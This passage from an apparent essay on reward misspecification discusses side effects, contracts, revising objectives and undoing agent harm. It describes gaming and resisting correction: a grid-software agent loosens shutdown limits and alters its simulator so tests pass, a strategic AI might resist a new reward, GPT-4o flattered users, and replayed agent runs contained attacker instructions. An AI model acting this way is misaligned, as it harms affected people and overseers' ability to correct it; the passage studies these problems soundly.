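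The designer could therefore try to restrict the agent to a short list of plans. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and finding it may require the designer to know the plans' true values. If the engineers add the vent to the list, the choice of proxy depends on its true value too.

Skalse and colleagues point out that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. In the example, the proxy is hackable because the agent can mix plans, but an agent that maximises the proxy will always choose the careful plan, which is the best possible outcome. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, but they wanted one that didn't depend on how an agent searches for better policies, because training is often unpredictable.

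They also suggest ignoring reversals that make only a small difference to the true reward. For example, a policy that uses the careful plan 95% of the time and landfill otherwise scores 0.95 on the proxy and has a true value of 3.65. One that uses the careful plan 94% of the time and idles otherwise scores 0.94 and has a true value of 3.76. The proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order, but their true values differ by only 0.11. Under the theorem this would count as a failure, but a bounded seal might allow it.

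*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a standard closer to a bounded seal. It compares the agent with a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it achieves less true reward than the base policy does. If the base policy at the plant is to idle, the careful plan achieves much more true reward than the base policy, and the vent plan achieves 10.5 less.

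*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, designers can meet this weaker standard by repairing a reward function with feedback. But the standard limits the total loss, not the harm to any particular group. A plan that made 30 tonnes and did 29 tonnes' worth of harm to the people downwind would pass, with a true value of 1, but would leave those people much worse off than the vent plan would.

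### How much the designer would have to say

Instead of accepting omissions, a designer could try to give the agent far more information about what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calculates a minimum for an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes:

information needed ≥ *D* / *p*

*D* is measured in bits and grows as safe outcomes become rarer. *p* is the probability that a capable agent would succeed if it tried to bring about the easiest outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula divides by *p* because the agent may discover that the outcome the designer intended is impossible. It then needs to know which alternatives are safe, and the list of alternatives gets longer as *p* gets smaller.

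The paper's example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the shutdown limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A designer could patch either problem after noticing it. The paper accepts that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but argues that there are too many possible failures for anyone to list in advance. A full description of one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

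The minimum depends heavily on such estimates. If safe performance means an average true reward of 0.5, maximising an unrelated reward would achieve roughly 0.001, and *p* is one in a million, then *D* is about 4 bits. The minimum is then 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. The real requirement could be much higher, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the task is hopeless.

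The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, since an agent that learns it is bad to poison one river has presumably learned something about other rivers. The paper extends the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argues that the number of groups needed could still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This seems plausible for some kinds of similarity, but it does not show how well a learned objective could generalise.

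The paper's other main result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited abilities. Even if the designer provides very little information, some proxy combined with some amount of optimisation does better than a policy chosen with no information. This requires that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes turn out differently. The content system above is a simple illustration, because it did the most good partway through. The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists, but not where it is.

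### Contracts that leave things out

Economists and lawyers have a similar problem with contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

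Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the usual reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons why reward functions go wrong. People can't think of everything, extra terms take effort to write, and a court may be unable to verify what happened, much as a designer may not know how to train an agent on a certain aim. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework. That is fair, since they present a research agenda and no new theorem.

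They also draw on a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depended on test scores might neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI and argues that reward hacking is inevitable whenever the true objective has more dimensions than the evaluation. At the plant, the penalty on measured waste similarly drove the waste into the one place without a meter.

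Yet unforeseen events don't always prevent a good contract. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) show that if the parties can at least estimate how likely various gains and losses are, they can write the contract in terms of those gains and losses and fill in the physical details later.

In one of their examples, a buyer will need a good that nobody can yet describe, but both sides know how much it will be worth. Under the contract, the seller later describes a good, and the buyer either accepts it and pays that amount or rejects it and pays nothing. A seller who offers the wrong good earns nothing, so the two sides don't need to describe the right one in advance. For harder cases, one party announces the available actions and what each is worth to both sides. The other party can challenge the announcement, and large fines discourage false claims.

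The plant example shows that this is a real challenge to the general argument. The designer could reward the agent for the value of its product minus everybody's losses, without mentioning rivers, landfills or air. This description is also limited, but it covers the vent. The vent plan would score −10.5, so the agent would choose the careful plan even though no one had foreseen that gas could be released through a chimney.

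The theorem applies only if both parties learn afterwards what happened and a court can verify which actions were possible. The parties must also either be able to commit not to renegotiate or, under some further assumptions, be at least slightly averse to risk. The contract must not depend on details that affect nobody's gains or losses at the time.

Maskin and Tirole use the example of a worker who makes a widget to show why the last condition matters. The widget is blue if she works hard and red if she doesn't. Nobody cares about the colour, but it is perfect evidence of her effort. If the parties foresaw this, they could pay her for a blue widget. Otherwise, her pay has to depend on the widget's quality, which is partly due to luck, so she bears a risk that a contract based on colour would have removed.

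Maskin also notes in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* that unforeseen events can matter when the conditions fail. He and Tirole were criticizing economic models that assumed people could forecast their gains and losses perfectly but couldn't write a contract about them. They never claimed that real contracts are complete. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) discusses the same tension between assuming that parties are rational and assuming that contracts are costly to write.

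Maskin and Tirole's theorem shows how to complete a contract between its parties, but not how to seal it against harm to everyone else. For externalities, the main difficulty is that the people downwind of the plant aren't parties to the contract. The procedure relies on parties who know their own losses and can challenge a false report. The analysis extends to any number of parties, so in principle everyone affected could take part. But someone would have to identify those people before anyone knew about the vent, and people who aren't yet born can't challenge a report.

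### Agents in boxes

Another approach is to limit what the agent can affect, or has reason to affect, instead of describing everything it should protect. One example is a *boxed episodic agent*, which runs on a computer in a locked room with one human operator and no connection to the outside. It works in short episodes and tries to maximise only the reward it receives during the current one. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing that happens outside afterwards can change its reward, and it has no incentive to gain power there.

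This usefully removes an incentive, but not the effects. Suppose the operator asks for the best way to run the chemical plant and scores the answer on how many tonnes it promises. The agent recommends using the vent, the operator opens the door and passes on the recommendation, and the people downwind are harmed. Neither this agent nor the one that ran the plant directly intended to hurt them.

The design also relies on the box. The agent can influence the operator during the episode, and if it found a way to change its reward by affecting something outside the room while still inside, it would have a reason to do so. A stronger box, such as one where the operator agrees to take out only a yes or a no, would reduce this risk, but even that answer can matter if the question is whether to open the vent.

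If nobody ever used its answers, a boxed agent could be nearly as harmless as a chess program, but it would be of little use for running a plant. Callon makes a similar point about the car that nobody would want to buy. Boxing makes most sense when someone can check the answer before using it. A mathematician who asks for a proof can have another program verify every step, so a false proof does no damage. No equivalent check exists for a chemical process whose main danger nobody has thought of.

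### Where markets and optimisers differ

Comparing AI systems to markets can mislead in both directions, because some differences make an AI's objective harder to seal than a market transaction, and others make it easier.

| | Markets | AI optimisers | For the AI, sealing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the terms | Law, custom and conscience fill many of them | A pure reward maximiser ignores whatever its reward omits | Harder |
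| Objections | Managers may respond to shame or protest | Objections matter only if they affect the reward or lead someone to intervene | Harder |
| Copies | Different firms make different mistakes | Many copies can share the same omission | Harder |
| Aims | People bring their own aims to a contract | The designer chooses the objective | Easier |
| Changes | The other party may want payment for new terms | The designer can often just rewrite the reward | Easier |
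| Actions | Workers and goods have abilities that no contract removes | The designer can limit some agents to a short list | Easier |
| Testing | Nobody can rerun an economy | The designer can rerun a simulation thousands of times | Easier |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the gaps in a contract's terms are especially important. A worker hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase in her way, although her contract pays only for boxes, because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. They call such obligations *implied terms*, and argue that AI systems will need some way to consult the norms that supply them. They don't propose programming in a fixed set of norms, which they think would be as impossible as writing a complete contract.

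They take this idea partly from Granovetter. The box-carrier fits both his emphasis on relationships and Callon's emphasis on ignoring them, because she ignores nearly everything about her employer's life except the vase.

Implied terms are less reliable for people outside the deal. The vase probably belongs to the employer, who can punish the worker for breaking it. The managers of Callon's chemical plant had laws, neighbours and consciences to restrain them, but they still didn't take the fishermen into account. So people probably differ less from pure reward maximisers on externalities than the vase example suggests. They differ even less from language models, which have learned a good deal about human norms, though they don't always act on them.

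The advantages on the AI side also have limits. The designer chooses the objective, but any error in it puts the agent at odds with the designer from then on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a sufficiently strategic AI might resist a new reward function, so the designer would in effect have to buy it out, as a company might pay a supplier to accept new terms. Most current systems are far easier to change.

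Testing is perhaps designers' largest practical advantage. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* points out that designers know the internal structure of a learned reward model and can often calculate how its output responds to small changes. Employers can rarely do this with the people who judge their staff. A designer could also let the plant's agent search for high-scoring plans in a simulation before giving it control of any valves. A plan to use the vent would quickly appear at the top of the list, but the simulation would show the harm only if someone had included the people downwind.

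## Revising an objective after its side effects appear

The designer's simulation left out the people downwind of the hypothetical plant, but they can complain once the vent is open. The designer could then add a penalty for gas to the objective, just as a regulator charges for waste in a river. This is simple if everyone agrees that the gas does harm, that it comes from the plant and that these are the people it hurts, but often they agree on none of this.

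### Hot and cold situations

In his 1998 essay on overflowing, Callon calls a situation *cold* when people already agree about what is escaping from a frame, who is responsible and who suffers. They can then calculate what to do. For example, meters may accurately measure the pollution in a river, with one known polluter and fishermen who can add up their losses. In a *hot* situation, people dispute all of these points, including who is affected.

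Mad cow disease was a hot situation in the 1990s because nobody could say with confidence what prions, the proteins behind the disease, would do to people who ate beef. *Acting in an Uncertain World* (Callon, Lascoumes and Barthe, 2009) describes how the British agriculture minister tried to calm the public by having his young daughter eat a hamburger in front of television cameras.

They use *risk* only for dangers that people can describe in advance, even if nobody knows whether they will happen. Under *uncertainty*, some of the possible outcomes are unknown, and better probability estimates don't reveal them. Pigou's tax and the impact penalty were both designed for something close to a cold situation, because both require someone to know at least roughly what to measure.

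In *Civilizing markets*, Callon argues that every market is partly hot, and that new ones are mostly hot. One reason is that some affected groups form only after the market does. Under carbon trading, some farmers lost their land to projects, and some people in rich countries lived near factories that bought credits and then polluted more. The market's designers could not have consulted them beforehand as people harmed by carbon trading, because it did not exist yet. The same would be true of anyone harmed by a new use of an AI system.

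### A dispute over nuclear waste

Callon and colleagues use the term *hybrid forum* for the public disputes in which people work out hot situations. They are forums because anyone concerned can join, and hybrid because experts, politicians and laypeople argue about ethics, economics and physics together.

One of their cases began in March 1987, when officials in four French departments called local politicians to briefings at a day's notice. ANDRA, the national agency for radioactive waste, wanted to bury waste more than 400 metres down, in rock that had been stable for millions of years. Its experts thought the great advantage of this "geological safe" was that nobody would need to predict how future societies would behave. They planned to explore four sites and choose one.

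Nobody had invited the residents, but they formed associations and brought in independent nuclear specialists, who told them that burial was only one line of research. Scientists had also considered transmutation, which would turn long-lived radioactive elements into less troublesome ones, but had dropped it without much investigation. Poultry farmers in Bresse, a region famous for its chickens, raised a danger the geologists had not thought of, which was that shoppers might stop buying the chickens if they associated the region with nuclear waste, even if none ever leaked.

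The protests grew until riot police had to protect ANDRA's technicians. The government suspended the work in 1990, and a law of December 1991 postponed the choice while researchers explored three options under independent review. In 2006 parliament chose deep burial after all, but required by law that it remain reversible for at least a century.

The plan that emerged after almost twenty years of dispute resembles the original, but it lets people change their minds. The original was meant to work even after everyone had forgotten the site. Experts had treated its irreversibility as a selling point, while residents had asked in 1987 whether it was reasonable to bury the waste irreversibly.

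Laypeople can also notice smaller problems. At a Japanese conference on gene therapy, a doctor showed a panel of citizens the consent form he gave patients, which he had tested carefully. The citizens found it incomprehensible, and one pointed out that it asked patients to leave their bodies to medicine if the treatment had "an unfortunate outcome".

### Cost, delay and capture

Callon asks whether forums, which he calls "difficult and costly experiments", are necessary. He answers that neither economists nor traders can design a new market alone when nobody knows how people or the climate will react. His answer is convincing for carbon trading or nuclear waste, but less so for the thousands of small changes that a software company makes in a year, most of which would do too little harm to justify the expense of a forum.

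Delay can also harm people. While France was deciding, the waste stayed in storage on the surface, where it also needs guarding. And some people gain from delay. Callon and colleagues describe another case, in which villagers blamed a high-voltage power line for headaches and cancers. The research was inconclusive, and Callon and colleagues remark that some of those involved had an interest in keeping it that way, and invite the reader to imagine the electricity company's position if somebody proved the danger.

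The legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff made the harshest criticism of the gene therapy conference, at a symposium in Japan. She said that agreement often comes at the expense of opponents who could not speak or had been silenced. A private foundation had paid for the conference and no government had asked for it, so she doubted that any decision would follow, and called it "a parody of democracy". Callon, who was there, agreed with her about consensus. Whoever organises a forum chooses the question, the experts and the guests, and can use the result to claim public support. The French protests were harder to co-opt because the residents had organised themselves, but the protests also came close to a riot.

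### A stated reward as evidence

Alignment researchers have studied revision mostly as a problem for one designer and one agent. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as the final word. The agent asks how likely the designer would have been to write this reward if they really wanted something else:

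probability of a true reward, given the stated one ∝ prior probability of that true reward × probability that a designer who wanted it would write the stated one

"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind. A reward therefore gives good evidence of what the designer wants in those environments and very little evidence about others. In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. An ordinary agent would follow the reward literally and might walk through the lava. The designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so an agent using inverse reward design remains uncertain about lava and plans cautiously, taking a route around it.

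When the designer of the invented plant's reward set a penalty of 2 points for each unit of waste in the river or the landfill, no plan released anything into the air, so the reward is no evidence of how harmful gas is. Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to a unit of gas doing 0, 2 or 4 points of harm. The vent plan makes 9.5 tonnes and 5 units of gas, so it is worth 9.5, −0.5 or −10.5 points, which averages −0.5. The careful plan is worth 4 points in every case, so the agent picks it, even though it has no information about the people downwind.

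The result depends on what the agent believed at the start. If it thought gas had a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of doing 4 points of harm, the vent plan would average 7.5 and the agent would open the vent. An agent that planned for the worst case would still refuse, but it would also refuse to release pure oxygen. Both agents need to represent the air separately, because an agent that tracked only tonnes, river and landfill could not be uncertain about harm to the air.

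### Acting before the true objective arrives

An uncertain agent could do better if it expected to learn the true reward function later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study this situation as a *delayed specification game*. A human knows the true reward function and reveals it in full at a later time, which the agent cannot influence. Until then, the agent knows only which reward functions are possible and how likely each one is. Similarly, a taxi driver between customers does well to wait somewhere convenient for many possible trips.

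They prove that the best strategy maximises a sum of two quantities:

expected score = average reward until the revelation + average value of the best the agent can do afterwards

Both averages run over the possible true rewards, and later rewards may count for less.

Suppose the plant has 11 days left to run and can follow only two plans. The fast plan makes 10 tonnes a day, but a single day of it permanently wipes out the river's fish. The careful plan makes 6 tonnes a day and keeps the fish alive. The agent assigns a 50% chance that only tonnes count, at 1 point each, and a 50% chance that each day with living fish also earns 6 points. A day of the careful plan is worth either 6 or 12 points, an average of 9, so the fast plan looks better at 10.

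But if the fish are still alive when the agent learns whether they count, it can choose its plan accordingly. If only tonnes count, it can switch to the fast plan and earn 10 a day. If the fish count too, it can stay careful and earn 12, so the average is 11. If the fish are already dead, it earns 10 in either case.

| The agent learns the truth after | Fast from the start | Careful until then |
|---|---|---|
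| 1 day | 110 | **119** |
| 5 days | 110 | **111** |
| 6 days | **110** | 109 |
| Never | **110** | 99 |

The agent protects the fish only if it expects an answer within five days. In the first two rows, the fish are worth protecting because somebody may soon say that they matter, not because the reward gives them more weight there.

This gives a reason for impact penalties that does not depend on disliking change. Turner and colleagues show that if the agent has a fixed chance *p* of learning the truth at each step, it can play the game perfectly by maximising

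average reward − *p* / (1 − *p*) × (what it could achieve after doing nothing − what it can achieve now)

"Achieve" again means the best possible total, averaged over the possible true rewards. The formula looks much like attainable utility preservation (AUP), with *p*/(1 − *p*) in place of λ. This weight is about 0.11 when *p* is 10% per step, and 1 when *p* is 50%. A designer who expects to correct an agent often should therefore make the agent give more weight to keeping its options open.

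The match is incomplete in two ways. First, the term for what the agent could have achieved by doing nothing is the same whatever the agent does, so it lowers every plan's score equally and never affects the choice. The theorem therefore justifies preserving options but doesn't favour any particular baseline. Second, the theorem's objective rewards the agent for gaining abilities, whereas AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues warn that outside the game, an agent that wants more power may stop people from correcting it. They acknowledge that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution, and that choosing a baseline remains more art than science.

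Their experiments reused two gridworlds, the room with the box and the room with a person walking back and forth. They let an AUP agent and an agent with no penalty act for ten steps, then scored how well each could do if it switched to a new objective. Over 1,000 random objectives, the AUP agent did better 78% of the time in the room with the box but only 49% in the room with the person, and they could not explain the difference. The AUP agent did far better on the designer's true objective in both rooms. It did only slightly worse on the exact opposite of that objective, so it had kept the ability to pursue either one.

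The game leaves out the difficulty that concerns Callon, because its human knows the true objective from the start and only has to announce it. The French residents of 1987 formed their opinion about nuclear waste by arguing with experts and with each other, so officials could not have collected it beforehand. The poultry farmers' worry became part of the question only because they raised it. If an agent waits to be told the true objective, there may not be one until the agent's own actions start a dispute.

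### When ChatGPT flattered its users

OpenAI had to revise an objective quickly in April 2025. It described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. An update that finished rolling out on April 25 made the model noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

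OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the causes, so the new signal may have been only part of the problem.

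Before the launch, the new version did well in automated tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

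OpenAI spent the next two days watching how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new versions before launch, and give more weight to what testers notice by hand. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. These changes affect who can stop a bad objective more than they affect the objective itself.

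Several things made this revision unusually easy. The flattery appeared in replies that people read and could post online. OpenAI had kept the old model and ran the new one on its own servers, so it could replace every copy at once. A company that has released a model's weights for anyone to download cannot do that. The people complaining were customers, whose opinions OpenAI already collected.

Only the person in the conversation can use the buttons under a reply to rate it. If ChatGPT encourages a man to send his sister a furious message, he may press thumbs-up, but his sister can't rate the reply.

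### Outsiders who push back

The sister could write to OpenAI, but it might not listen. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) proposes *protective optimization technologies*, tools that people can use without the owner's help to change what goes into a harmful system so that it does less harm. The people affected are well placed to use these tools because they know their own losses better than the owner does.

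The navigation app Waze sends drivers along the fastest route. When the highway was busy, it sent them through Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York City, until rush-hour traffic filled the streets. The town briefly closed its roads to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal.

Kulynych and colleagues worked out which streets the town could slow down instead, for example with speed bumps or traffic lights. In their model of Leonia, which has 661 stretches of road, crossing the town takes about 4 minutes. They assumed that Waze diverts drivers through the town whenever the highway takes longer than that, which happens when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town made the best-chosen streets 25% slower, Waze would not divert drivers until highway traffic slowed to 26 miles per hour. If it made them 75% slower, that threshold would drop to 19 miles per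 hour.

Speed bumps would let Leonia influence Waze's routes without changing its objective. The objective counts minutes but ignores noise, fumes and children crossing the road, and speed bumps would add minutes to the route through town. In Callon's example of the dioxin factory, it took laboratories and courts to make the managers count deaths in money, whereas Leonia would need only some speed bumps. The fishermen could do something similar only if they had a way to reduce the plant's output of chemicals, and most people harmed by a system have no such means.

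The remedy also has side effects. Residents' journeys take longer, and the diverted cars probably go through some other town. If highway traffic stops completely, Leonia is the faster route however slow its streets are. Kulynych and colleagues also tried a tool against unfair credit scoring, in which volunteers take out and repay carefully chosen loans so that the bank's model learns to approve similar applicants. In a simulation, ten such loans prevented nine wrongful rejections in the target group, but they also led the bank to approve more people who would not repay. If several groups use such tools against each other, the groups with the most money and expertise, which need the tools least, will probably win.

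### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders cannot see some harms until it is too late, because the harms start in a model that the company has not released. In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to let outsiders look earlier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

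There is already some evidence that reviewers' access to unpublished material matters. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

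These assessors are still far from being a hybrid forum. The companies choose them and agree what they will examine, so Jasanoff's worry about who sets the question applies. They are also specialists in AI, and may be no more likely than the geologists were to think of the poultry farmers. They might quickly find the source of a side effect, as an assessor inside the chemical plant would find the vent, but never meet the people it affects.

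### Can someone undo the damage?

Revising an objective after its side effects appear may come too late to undo the harm, just as a complaint made after a river's fish have died can only protect other rivers. One way to leave time for revision is to penalize an AI agent for losing future options. Another is to check, before the agent acts, whether anybody could reverse the action.

Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes are meant for this. An agent can restore something exactly only if it has a full record of the earlier state and permission to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or used the changed version. Their list of 536 tools for AI agents includes 333 that only read information. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. Sufi's own ratings put 67 tools in a worse class than these draft labels did, and 6 in a better one.

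In their experiments, an undo command often worked only under certain conditions. Reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved draft in a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Restoring a saved copy of a text file can erase later work, but a method that merged the old version with later edits removed the agent's change and kept a person's new paragraph. When the agent and the person had changed the same line, the method stopped and left the conflict for someone to resolve.

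Asking a person before each risky action avoids some side effects, but it interrupts people often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. Their software would have interrupted the 1,209 ordinary runs 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. It would have paused all 29 of the harmful actions they could trace to an attack, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that asked before any change. It caught the extra 11 only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak. Nobody answered the questions in the replay, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks people would have stopped.

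Software can also make it easier to undo an agent's actions. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and running programs at chosen moments. For changes on other computers, such as updates to a remote database, it records the steps that would reverse them. In tests on system and database administration, this added only 1% to 3% to the time a task took. The agent keeps a note of what it tried and how it failed, to avoid repeating the mistake. But the system can reverse a remote change only if the remote service offers a way to do it.

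When no saved state will do, the agent has to repair the damage. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 50 tasks that begin after an agent has already done harm, such as exposing private data or running malicious software. They collected 1,130 judgments from people comparing repair plans, who tended to prefer quick plans aimed at the immediate problem over thorough ones. They then used these judgments to train a small model that picks the best of ten plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human judges preferred the resulting repairs to those of Claude alone about 67% of the time, a gap of 120 points on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. Using a written list of criteria instead of the trained model gave a gain of 75 points.

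These figures compare one repair with another and don't show how often a repair fully worked. People also disagreed about which plans were good. On the 130 pairs that two people judged independently, agreement was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues think this reflects real differences in values, which seems plausible, although some of it may be carelessness. If they are right, repair after an accident is also partly a hot situation.

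In the test, the agent is also told that harm has occurred. In practice, someone has to notice the harm first. The method that adjusts λ after each observed loss shares this weakness.

### What revision cannot repair

In one of the recovery tasks, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company-wide channel. The agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team still has access, shares the file in the right place and explains the mistake. This is probably the best anyone could do, but colleagues who opened the file still know what was in it.

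Revising an objective cannot bring back extinct fish or dead patients. Revision is also difficult when other people have come to rely on the changes the objective caused. A town that has grown up around a polluting plant may need its wages, so closing the plant does new harm, and the people who would have objected at the start may have moved away. Revision also cannot help people who never find out what hurt them or who are not yet born.

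Even when everything is reversible, the losses from before the revision remain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which an optimiser eventually drives every omitted attribute to its lowest level, suggests that these losses can grow until someone intervenes. Suppose the hypothetical plant runs the vent plan every day. Each day is worth 14.5 less than a day of the careful plan. If the designer reacted in four days, about as fast as OpenAI did, the total loss would be 58. If the people downwind needed two years to connect their coughs with the chimney, it would be more than 10,000. A correct charge on gas would then stop the plant from using the vent, but it would not compensate those people for the harm already done.
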